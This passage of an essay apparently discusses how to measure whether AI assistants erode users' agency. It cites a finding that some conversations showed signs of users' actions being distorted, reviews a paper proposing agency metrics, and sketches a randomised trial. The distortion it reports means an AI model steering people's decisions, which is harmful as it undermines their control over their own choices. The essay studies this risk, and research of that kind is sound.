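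None of this establishes that the user was harmed. About 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions contained signs that the user's actions had been distorted. The other 98% could include users who were happy with the result, regretted it but never told Claude, or never noticed a problem.

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes new metrics that may eventually help to assess whether an AI agent preserves a person's agency over time. Its opening example is an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten it or deliberately refused it, but a system that counts only doses taken will treat both as failures. The paper's listed contributions are a definition, a framework, a survey of possible designs and a research agenda, but they do not include a study to validate the metrics. To validate them, researchers would need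 to show that a good score predicts something that matters independently, such as whether people can still manage without the system or stand by their choices later.

A randomised trial could come closer to measuring harm. Some users would get an assistant that drafts a message to a partner at once, and others would get one that first asks what they want to say. A month later, the researchers would ask both groups whether they stood by what they had sent. They would also need to record each person's aims and values at the start, because someone whose values had shifted might stand by a message she would once have rejected. The trial should exclude people in immediate danger because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, getting them to safety has to come before protecting their independence.
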